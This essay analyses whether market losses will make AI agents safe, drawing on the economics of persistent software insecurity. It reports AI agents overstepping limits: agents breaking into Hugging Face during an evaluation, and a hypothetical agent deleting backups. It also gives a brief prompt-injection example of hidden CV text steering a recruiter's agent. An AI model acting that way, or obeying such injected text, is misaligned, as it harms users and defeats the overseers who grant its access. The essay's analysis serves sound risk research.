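# Persistent software insecurity as evidence against self-correcting AI agent safety

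## The argument and the terms it uses

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether the losses from ordinary failures will make AI agents safe. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. For example, an agent might book a hotel room, pay for it and email the receipt, where a chatbot would only recommend the hotel. Self-correction is the process in which losses from agents' mistakes, such as a wrong booking or a deleted folder, lead vendors and users to remove the causes without a law compelling them. A restaurant goes through the same process when a few customers fall ill, trade drops and the owner changes the fish supplier. Some people expect self-correction to happen well before an agent does catastrophic damage.

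Sceptics answer by pointing to commercial software. Break-ins have cost its users a great deal of money for decades, and companies still ship programs with flaws that let intruders in. If cost alone made products safe, they argue, software ought to be safe by now.

The catastrophe in dispute is an accident, with no attacker and no power-seeking agent. For example, a company might ask an agent to free up storage, and the agent might delete the backups along with the unneeded files because nothing in the request ruled that out. The disruption would be expensive but brief if the agent had access to one office's files, but it could be a disaster if the agent had access to the records of a national payment system.

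### The case for self-correction

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think the companies that develop or deploy AI systems should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents. In many cases, they argue, "market forces will provide an adequate incentive", because a poorly controlled AI system makes too many errors to be worth using. They think safety regulation should fill any gaps.

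They also argue from the order in which organisations extend trust. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it takes the request so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. A system with that fault would therefore fail on errands long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. This works even if nobody foresees the catastrophe, as long as the fault appears early, on a low-stakes task, and is seen by someone who can stop the robot.

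Narayanan and Kapoor make the point about markets when they discuss accidents, and the point about the robot when they discuss misalignment, in which a system works as designed or commanded but the design or command missed what people wanted. Both arguments are relevant to a reckless agent, which falls somewhere between the two categories because it pursues roughly the right goal but ignores limits that its user never thought to spell out.

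The essay also admits exceptions. Competition might become so intense that the usual patterns break down. An agent might escape from an obscure deployer and copy itself, which the essay treats as misalignment and considers speculative. And a deployer might be so large that its later bankruptcy would be little consolation, as with an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophically widespread data loss. This last exception matters most here because a large company could cause it with one bad mistake, without an adversary or an ambitious agent.

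Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that markets ensure safety by themselves. They write that market failures are common without regulation because consumers find it hard to assess how safe a product is. They list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They give self-driving cars as a favourable example and social media as an unfavourable one.

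Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved further. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That already moves away from self-correction, because liability works through law. They also maintain that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, as their original view would predict. That seems right, but self-correction also requires somebody to act on the early warning.

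### The software counterexample

The sceptics' argument uses two terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not want. A breach is an incident in which someone gains unauthorised access to data or systems, for example by exploiting a vulnerability.

1. Breaches and other security failures were costly, and went on being costly for decades.
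2. The costs did not produce secure software.
3. The causes were features of the market: who paid for failures, what buyers could judge, and what vendors had to answer for.
4. Vendors sell AI agents in the same kind of market.
5. Therefore costly small failures of AI agents need not prevent a large one.

The premise that security failures were costly is hard to doubt. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls working on security at an investment bank in January 2003, when a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) called SQL Slammer crippled internet traffic worldwide. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week, and Healey counted millions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 together cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars. The premise would hold even if this estimate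 were several times too high.

The claim that the costs failed to produce secure software is more open to argument. The world has spent nearly 40 years patching the same types of flaw that caused the first internet crash in 1988, according to *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025), the University of Oxford's announcement of a talk by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. But the forum post *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* argues that software has generally become more secure, and cites products with very strong guarantees, such as seL4, an operating-system core that its makers verified mathematically. Healey himself reports that after the worms, companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft into massive changes, in which 8,500 employees stopped developing Windows features while security engineers spent two months retraining the staff.

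Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of cybersecurity as one of successful adaptation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they credit bug bounties (payments to people who report vulnerabilities), better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching, though they grant that the transition was not painless. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, a 2026 forum post, takes the rise of security firms such as CrowdStrike as proof that expensive breaches create a market for safety. They do, but much of what that market sells works around flaws in software without fixing them. The premise is most defensible as the modest claim that the costs of insecurity did not make software secure enough to stop costly breaches, which could be true even if security improved a lot.

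Part of the reason the market leaves software insecure is externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. SQL Slammer flooded networks with traffic, which slowed the connections of people who had never bought the vulnerable product. Customers who had bought it faced a liability disclaimer, a term in the software licence by which a vendor refuses or caps responsibility for the harm its product causes.

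Buyers also lack information about how secure software is. Economists distinguish experience goods, such as a meal, whose quality buyers learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even afterwards. A mechanic's advice to replace a part is a credence good, because the car might have run just as well with the old part. Security is closer to a credence good, since a company that has suffered no breach cannot easily tell whether its software is sound or nobody has attacked it yet. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, good ones earn no premium and may disappear. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

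The argument depends most on the comparison with agents, which is also the part least supported by measurement. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) observes that organisations building AI systems face heavy pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues similarly that the risk that builds up when nobody verifies agents' work has no price, so private incentives favour speed over checking. These arguments from economic theory are reasonable, but they do not show that buyers of agents are as badly placed as buyers of software.

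Buyers of agents look better placed in one respect. Someone whose agent deletes a folder will probably notice that afternoon, so everyday reliability is an experience good. But a month of good service gives a customer almost no information about a mistake that an agent makes once in a million actions, and a catastrophic mistake would presumably be rare.

Attackers also complicate the comparison. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white type to a CV telling the recruiter's agent to rank that CV first. In such cases agent safety and software security are nearly the same problem. But when an agent causes an accident through recklessness, no attacker is looking for the flaw or for a way around the repair.

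Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only a limited conclusion. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that costly failures always get fixed, but Narayanan and Kapoor claimed this only "in many cases". The counterexample also doesn't show that agents will develop as software did, since other industries developed differently and agents may resemble one of those more. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that electricity may be the wrong reference class for AI, and the same objection applies to software. Insecure software has caused decades of expensive trouble but, so far, no disaster on the scale of the data loss that Narayanan and Kapoor imagine. Its history is evidence that the causes of small failures can persist, but it leaves open whether those causes also produce very large ones.

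### Four conditions for self-correction

Asking what self-correction needs in order to work is more useful than asking whether agents are "like software". Self-correction needs four things. The losses from a failure have to fall on whoever can fix the fault. Someone has to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. A fix has to be affordable. And small failures have to share causes with large ones, because otherwise fixing the small ones won't help prevent the large ones.

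*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models how the cost of an AI system's mistakes can fall mainly on the firms that use it rather than on its provider. In the model, a single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. When the chatbot makes a mistake, the firm bears the loss, which affects the provider only indirectly, through the fee it can negotiate.

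In this model, competition generally drives the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, which supports the optimists' view. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its fee does not capture the full value of a safer model. That shortfall affects every firm, since all of them benefit from the provider's training, while each firm's own training benefits only itself. Tsoy notes that the incentives can resemble those in information security, and restricts the model to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophic risks. So even with small failures, where self-correction ought to work best, the losses may not fall fully on those who could prevent them. The problem is worse when the victim has no connection to the supply chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people depicted in fake intimate images.

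According to the same report| companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a related contrast between transport and social media. People can usually attribute a crash to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Even a conspicuous failure can take time to trace. According to Reuters reporting cited by Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

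Noticing a failure is also easier than finding its cause. *Security Mindset*, a forum post about two decades of software security failures, describes how its writer reported the same vulnerability to the same organisation every year. A form on the organisation's website let attackers insert code that other visitors' browsers would run. The lasting fix would have been to encode whatever the site displayed, so that browsers would treat it as plain text. The developers instead wrote ever more complicated filters to block the attack in the latest report, and the next year a slightly different attack got through.

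On affordability, Tsoy's model shows why a company might stop short of a complete fix. The cost of producing one unit, including the cost of safety accidents, is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β, a positive number, describes how easily the model learns. If β is one half, a company must quadruple its data to halve the penalty, and quadruple it again for the next halving. Each item of data costs the same while the benefit shrinks, so a company that maximises profit stops when the next item costs more than it saves. Some failures remain. How many depends partly on b, and so on how much of the damage the company itself has to pay for.

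Sometimes, though, companies do not use a fix that is available. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the recent testing failures at leading AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but warn that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

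The link between small failures and large ones is the hardest of the four to check in advance. Frequent small failures can teach people nothing about a large one that has a different cause. The paperclip robot is a favourable case, because the same over-literalness would produce both the theft and the disaster. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay on how commercial demand could push companies to make AI systems do what people intend, quotes the worry that companies which solve only the problems blocking deployment will end up with systems that merely appear safe. For example, a vendor whose agent keeps deleting files could block the delete command without fixing the agent's tendency to take shortcuts. Complaints would stop, and customers would start to trust the agent with more important systems.

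## Trend data: has software stayed insecure?

Whether software has stayed insecure depends on the measure used, such as reported vulnerabilities, breaches, money lost, or the effort needed to break into a particular product. Software can become safer by one of these measures and more dangerous by another. If a browser maker doubles its reward for reporting flaws, reported vulnerabilities will go up, but the browser will become harder to attack as its programmers fix them.

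| Measure | What moves it besides the security of the software |
|---|---|
| Reported vulnerabilities | How much software exists, how many people search it, how easy it is to file a report |
| Breaches | How many organisations hold data online, whether the law makes them disclose |
| Losses | How much business happens online, what the estimate includes |
| Effort needed to break a product | How good the attackers' tools are |

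The effort needed to break a product is the most relevant of these measures to the argument, because a vendor that removes the causes of failure should end up with a product that is harder to break. It also has the worst data, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched the software, for how long, or how skilled they were, as Ozment and Schechter point out in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Prices might be a better source. If people traded previously unknown vulnerabilities openly, the price of one would roughly reflect the labour needed to find it. But the organisations buying vulnerabilities at the time kept their prices secret.

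### Counts, breaches and losses

The longest data series counts reported vulnerabilities. ICAT, a US government database, added 1,307 in 2002, according to Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Its successor, the National Vulnerability Database, added about 48,000 in 2025. This 37-fold increase does not show that software became less secure, because counts also rise when people start looking for vulnerabilities. For example, after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, its developers tripled their monthly rate of changes and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

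Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and far fewer for two Apache products, a web server and the Tomcat application server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in the number of fixes over time may therefore partly reflect staffing, although the causation could run the other way, since more reports require more people to fix them.

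Breach counts have a similar problem. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2015) analysed a public record of US data breaches and found that neither their size nor their frequency had increased over the previous decade. A few breaches are vastly larger than the typical one, so two or three of these in quick succession can look like a trend. But the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, has since recorded a rise, from about 780 breaches in 2015 to more than 3,000 in 2024. New disclosure laws explain little of this rise, because nearly all US states already had such laws by 2015.

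Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, objected to raw counts and instead divided measures of cybercrime by measures of the internet's size, as road-safety statisticians divide deaths by miles driven. The adjusted figures mostly improved, or at least worsened more slowly than the raw ones. This adjustment is right for estimating an individual's risk, but less useful for judging the chance of one enormous accident, which depends on how much is exposed in total.

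Losses are even harder to interpret. In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) revisited their estimates from seven years earlier. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more online. Much of the money lost to cybercrime also has little to do with software flaws, as when a con artist talks a pensioner into making a transfer.

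All these series combine many products, and a single product can improve while the total gets worse. A column in Communications of the ACM describes Windows 10 as far more secure than Windows XP, but says the industry as a whole is probably creating vulnerabilities faster than it removes them. It bases the second claim on the same ambiguous breach counts. The Windows comparison is more convincing, and it counts against the sceptics. Android also improved when Google switched to memory-safe languages for new code, as a later section describes.

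### Does old code run out of flaws?

If finding and fixing flaws makes code more secure, researchers should find fewer vulnerabilities each year in code that nobody adds to. They can test this by working out when each flaw entered the code and how long it took to find.

Rescorla used 1,391 vulnerabilities from the ICAT database to test whether the rate of discovery falls over time. He also followed four operating-system releases from their launch: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a convincing fall in the rate. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, the rate clearly fell only for the 1999 group.

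Pooling all the flaws produces a misleading downward curve, because the data ended in 2002 and a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw. Even at face value, the shortest half-life the pooled data allowed was about 2.5 years, so half of the flaws in a program today would still be undiscovered after that time. Severe flaws were discovered slightly more slowly than the rest.

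Rescorla concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but the data did not rule out a falling rate either. Three of the four releases had downward slopes, and with only 39 or 51 flaws to analyze, a statistical test could easily miss a real decline.

The dates were also unreliable, as Ozment showed in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). People who report a flaw often test only the current version of a program, so ICAT could list a flaw as new when it was years old. This error makes flaws seem to have been found sooner than they were, so correcting it would strengthen Rescorla's case. But discovery dates could also be wrong by several months, and ICAT left out many flaws from before September 1999.

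Ozment and Schechter then assembled better data by hand for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose it partly because if flaws did not run out there, they presumably would not run out anywhere. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of such old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Based on the best-fitting model, they estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found roughly two thirds of the original flaws.

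This is better evidence than Rescorla's, and it points to real depletion. It also confirms that depletion is slow. Half of the old flaws that were eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years, in a product whose makers were hunting for them. Ozment and Schechter could not adjust for effort, so some of the decline might have occurred because people lost interest in old code.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox. In both products, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time. The most recent releases probably look better than they are, since many of their flaws have not yet been found, but the decline in OpenBSD goes back two decades. The density of flaws in new code, however, rose and fell from release to release, and Shi and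 colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The products seem to have become safer because people kept repairing existing code.

This is limited evidence about self-correction, because OpenBSD's developers audited their code out of a commitment to security and Firefox belongs to a non-profit foundation. Neither had to respond to the loss of paying customers. The two closed-source commercial systems in Rescorla's sample, Windows NT and Solaris, showed the least sign of a decline, though two products from the 1990s are weak evidence. Rescorla also considered whether embarrassment over published flaws pushes vendors to make more secure software. He knew of no good data showing that it does, and of some anecdotes suggesting that it doesn't.

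### What AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI models made it much cheaper to search old code thoroughly, and the results gave a new indication of how many flaws remained after decades of patching. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software.

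*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, is the best review of the evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The numbers exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Epoch AI warns against attributing the whole increase to Mythos' capabilities, because Anthropic also provided up to $100 million of free usage to search for vulnerabilities. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

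That objection is serious when judging how good the model is, but it matters much less when judging whether software had stayed insecure. The flaws existed whether a cleverer model or a bigger budget found them, and organisations with strong reasons to look had not found them before. Optimists can fairly reply that companies were now searching and repairing their software without a law compelling them to.

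Curl, a free tool for transferring data, may be an exception. Programmers had already audited it about as heavily as any code in the world, and had reportedly run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The simplest explanation is that people can find nearly all the vulnerabilities in a program if they search for long enough, though curl may still contain more that no current tool can find.

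Epoch AI is more confident that Claude Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them. On an index built from about fifteen tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausibly three to thirteen). The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that the model improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. Better models can therefore reduce the effort needed to break a product even if its code hasn't changed.

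The PHP2Shell emergency of October 2026 showed how long serious flaws can last in widely used software. PHP is a programming language that underpins 70% of websites, according to a report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Two flaws in it let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among the year's AI-discovered flaws. They affected versions as far back as PHP 5.4.0, according to *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026). That version came out in 2012, so the exposure had lasted 14 years. In May, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) had described an even older flaw, which researchers found by pairing AI models with human experts.

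News of the two flaws leaked before the fix came out on 21 October, and Amazon later identified an attempted attack from 17 October. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide, and some sites went offline until they could install the update. The damage was smaller than many people had feared. OffSeq's decoy servers, which record attacks, logged attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. One company's decoys can't measure attacks on the whole internet, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported something similar, and by December Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

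### Insecurity that society could afford

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that software is insecure but doubts that this matters very much. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he asks why none of the giant disasters that security experts had predicted for decades had happened. His answer is that many other protections surround software. A forged signature on a fax seldom does serious harm, because the deal also involves phone calls, meetings and bank transfers. Criminals leave traces, make mistakes and need accomplices to launder the money. He argues that society is used to a certain level of insecurity and only has to keep it from rising.

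In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko said that measures such as two-factor authentication and regular backups could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. Companies had known about these measures for decades but neglected them. He inferred that cybersecurity "has simply not been very important" to them, compared with the ordinary crime and mistakes they deal with every day.

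If Odlyzko is right, software is a weaker counterexample than the sceptics suppose, because the losses were never heavy enough to justify the cost and inconvenience of thorough security. Larger losses might have brought a larger response. His explanation is hard to distinguish from the obvious alternative, that the losses were heavy but fell on people who couldn't fix the software, because either would lead to the same neglect. The PHP2Shell emergency fits Odlyzko's view fairly well, since the flaws were old and widespread, and a hurried response seems to have limited the damage.

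Odlyzko's account is less reassuring about catastrophes. In the same interview, he said companies that had lost huge databases of personal information had not thought the risk important enough to justify strong security, and "now see that they were wrong." They learned from the large loss itself, but self-correction would have required them to learn from smaller losses beforehand. He also expects a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" one day. If the largest breaches are far larger than the typical one, as Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found, even a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence about how bad the worst event could be.

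Some of the protections Odlyzko relies on would also do little against a reckless AI agent. An agent that accidentally wipes a payment system's records needs no accomplice and has no money to launder. Odlyzko thinks society has contained the dangers of fast technologies largely by slowing things down, for example by keeping paper records of electronic votes, but companies often buy agents to eliminate slow manual steps. Backups would still help, as long as the agent couldn't delete them. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, largely accepts Odlyzko's description of the past but worries that it won't hold as computers gain autonomy and physical capabilities, because security will then be "a matter of life and death".

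The evidence supports a qualified version of the premise. During decades of costly breaches, developers removed many flaws from the products they kept searching. But in 2026 some of the world's most widely used software still contained serious flaws, a few of them more than ten years old, and society could bear the resulting losses.

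## Economic models of why insecure software sells

Economists have several explanations for why vendors keep selling software with serious flaws and customers keep buying it. Most go back to Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He expected poor security wherever the people who could protect a system were not the ones who would suffer if it failed, a pattern he had noticed in cash-machine fraud.

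Economic models can show how an incentive might keep software insecure, but not how much of the insecurity it accounts for, and few people have tried to measure that. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, say the research is thin and consists mostly of anecdotes and examples. They quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, who complained that little had been written about the gap between the risks a business has its own reasons to reduce and the risks society needs it to reduce.

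### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

Anderson took one of his explanations, the market for lemons, from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 200 used cars for sale, half of them good cars worth $3,000 each and half lemons worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will pay the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of lemons are eager to sell, but the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers soon notice that every car on offer is a lemon, and the price drops to $1,000. No good cars are sold, even if plenty of people would have paid $3,000 for a car they could trust.

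Now suppose two vendors sell accounting programs that customers can't tell apart. One spends heavily on security, so its program costs $2,200 a copy to produce and is worth $3,000 to a customer. The other spends almost nothing on security, so its program costs $700 a copy to produce and is worth $1,000. Customers will pay $2,000 for either. The careful vendor loses $200 on every sale, while the careless one makes $1,300.

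A software vendor, unlike the owner of a used car, can change its product's quality, so the careful vendor can stay in business by cutting its security budget. Customers then learn to expect bad security and pay only $1,000. This is wasteful because each secure copy would have been worth $800 more than it cost to make, while each insecure copy is worth only $300 more than its cost.

In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore apply the model to antivirus software. Customers who can't tell a good product from a bad one have no reason to pay $20 instead of $10, so vendors compete on price, and quality suffers.

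Taken literally, the model predicts that secure products will disappear, but they haven't. In a later textbook chapter, *Economics* (2020), Anderson himself observes that people who pay more for an iPhone get better security than Android users, though they may be paying for other things too. Buyers evidently know something about security, or at least about reputations. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why security earns too small a premium than as a prediction that it will earn none.

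Grigg (2008) raises a different objection in *The Market for Silver Bullets*. Akerlof's sellers know how good their cars are because they have driven them, but Grigg argues that sellers of security know as little as their customers. The owner of a burglar alarm, for example, can check that it beeps, but not that it will prevent a burglary. Even hiring a burglar to test it would prove little, because the next burglar might find a different gap. The manufacturer can't run a conclusive test either.

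Grigg thinks buyers in this position copy one another and settle on a standard set of products, known as best practice, whether or not the products make them safer. Anderson had also noticed that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

Grigg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. In a later blog post, Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he discusses research commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies in it rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers are ignorant, but Grigg concedes that he still has to show that sellers are too. He proposes comparing suppliers' claims with the number of incidents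 their customers suffer. Anderson and Moore partly agree with him, writing that in some cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is.

The disagreement affects what might fix the market. If vendors know how secure their products are, a warranty or a disclosure rule could reveal this to buyers. If nobody knows, someone first has to find a way to measure it. The flaws that AI models found in 2026 partly support Grigg, because many vendors had apparently been unaware of them for years.

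Vendors of AI agents probably know more than their customers about how often the agents make ordinary mistakes. They can run an agent through the same task thousands of times and count the failures, which most customers can't afford to do. The lemons model may therefore fit ordinary agent mistakes better than it fits software security. Catastrophic mistakes may be too rare for even the vendor to measure, in which case Grigg's account would fit them better.

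### Certification that the vendor pays for

Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and certification to counteract the lemons problem. Software vendors rarely offer guarantees, since their licences usually disclaim liability. Certification looks more promising, because an expert examiner could tell customers how secure a product is when they can't find out for themselves.

Whether security evaluation works depends partly on who pays the examiner. Under the Orange Book, an early US government standard for secure computer systems, the government examined products it would rely on itself, so it would suffer if an examiner missed a flaw. A later European scheme made vendors pay for the examination, and the international scheme that followed, the Common Criteria, kept this rule.

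A vendor that pays to have its own product examined wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it can look for the most lenient laboratory. Strict laboratories lose customers to lenient ones, while the people who will depend on the product have no say in the choice. Governments foresaw this and required laboratories to hold a licence, which they could lose for lax examinations.

Anderson did not think the threat worked. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. His experience is weak evidence about the typical evaluation, since bad evaluations are more likely to be disputed. Anderson and Moore go further and write that some schemes are so badly managed that "approved" products are less secure than random ones.

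A certificate can even harm the product's user. Anderson gives the example of someone facing a claim based on a forged digital signature. If the signing software is uncertified, a court might order its maker to hand over the technical documents, and an expert could look for the flaw. If the software is certified, the court may be more inclined to trust it.

### Costs that fall on strangers

Besides the lemons problem, which can explain why customers don't pay for security they would value, externalities can explain why they don't pay for security that would benefit someone else. In early 2000, vandals took over computers on poorly protected university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) that the universities found this a nuisance but did not bear most of the cost. Anderson credits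 Varian with the observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on software that protects her own machine, but would probably not spend even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

Computer owners' reluctance to pay for security that protects others can be expensive. Suppose that $1 of protection on each of a million computers would prevent an attack that would cost Amazon $5 million. The protection would save $4 million overall, but each owner would pay $1 and get nothing back. A vendor that included it would have to absorb the $1 million or charge customers for something they don't want, so it leaves the protection out.

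Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, objects that an externality alone does not prove a market failure, which he defines as a missed trade that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. His reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a rancher's cattle do $800 of damage to a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost $500. Even if the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher to build the fence, and both can gain. But if the fence costs $1,000, building it would waste $200, so it should not be built. We therefore can't tell from the damage alone whether the market has failed.

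Amazon could hardly bargain with a million computer owners, but Dourado thinks other arrangements can replace bargaining. An internet provider sets rules for all its customers, much as the owner of a bar decides whether people may smoke there. Security staff at different providers know one another and press each other to deal with infected machines. Victims can also protect themselves. A Georgian newspaper attacked during the Russian invasion of 2008 moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much sturdier infrastructure.

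Dourado is right that the contrast between $100 and $1 isn't decisive. If Amazon could defend itself for $500,000, spending a million dollars on other people's computers would be a mistake. His evidence that the informal arrangements work well is less convincing, because much of it comes from interviews by van Eeten and Bauer, who concluded that networks of hijacked computers were a market failure requiring collective action.

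Later events also count somewhat against Dourado. In October 2016, as Healey and colleagues recount, teenage hackers used hundreds of thousands of hijacked webcams and similar devices to disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Many of the devices still had their default passwords, which would have been easy to change, though Dourado could reply that persuading all those owners to do so would have been difficult.

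He also argues that a firm's own potential losses may be enough to make it careful. A bank would lose so much from a serious disruption that it may already take every precaution worth taking, even counting the benefits to other people. This is plausible when the firm suffers a large share of the damage, but much less so when outsiders suffer nearly all of it.

In 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. According to *Entries Tagged "externalities"* on the blog Schneier on Security, such a failure costs the company only a fraction of what it costs the global economy. Losses from a reckless AI agent in a payment system could fall just as unevenly, and the people whose payments failed would have had no chance to bargain with the agent's vendor beforehand.

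### Why it pays to ship early

Anderson's third explanation concerns timing. Software often has network effects, meaning a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People buy the operating system that runs the most programs, and programmers write for the one with the most users. Software also costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so the market leader can spread development costs over more customers than its rivals can.

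Switching costs then keep customers from leaving. In *Economics*, Anderson imagines a firm whose 100 employees each use Microsoft Office at $150 a copy, or $15,000 in total. A free alternative exists, but the firm would have to install it, convert its files and retrain its staff. The firm will switch if this costs less than $15,000. Otherwise it will stay, and Microsoft can raise the price until switching is almost worthwhile.

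Together these effects make it very valuable to win customers early. Suppose a vendor could delay its product by six months to remove flaws that would otherwise cost it $2 million. If a rival would use those six months to capture customers worth $10 million, the vendor would profit more by releasing the flawed product now. Its customers will find it hard to leave when the flaws are discovered, and it can fix the flaws later. Anderson summarises this attitude as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets.

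Strict security rules can also slow the race by making work harder for programmers, whom the maker of an operating system has to attract. Anderson thinks this is why Windows 95 and 98 had so little protection. Windows NT had more, but programmers could easily bypass it, and most programs ran with an administrator's powers whether they needed them or not.

This explanation allows for software to become more secure. Once a vendor has won its market, it has less reason to hurry and more reason to keep its customers happy. According to *Economics*, Microsoft made security a priority only after flaws had seriously annoyed its customers, and later versions of Windows had fewer and shorter-lived exploitable vulnerabilities. Healey and colleagues add that when a company as large as Microsoft or Google improves its security, it protects billions of devices at once, although a flaw in such a widely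 used product also puts all its users at risk.

The history of Windows therefore shows self-correction, but the correction came late and served the vendor's interests as well as the customers'. *Economics* cites a complaint by the security researcher Peter Gutmann that Microsoft put much more effort into protecting premium video from copying than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

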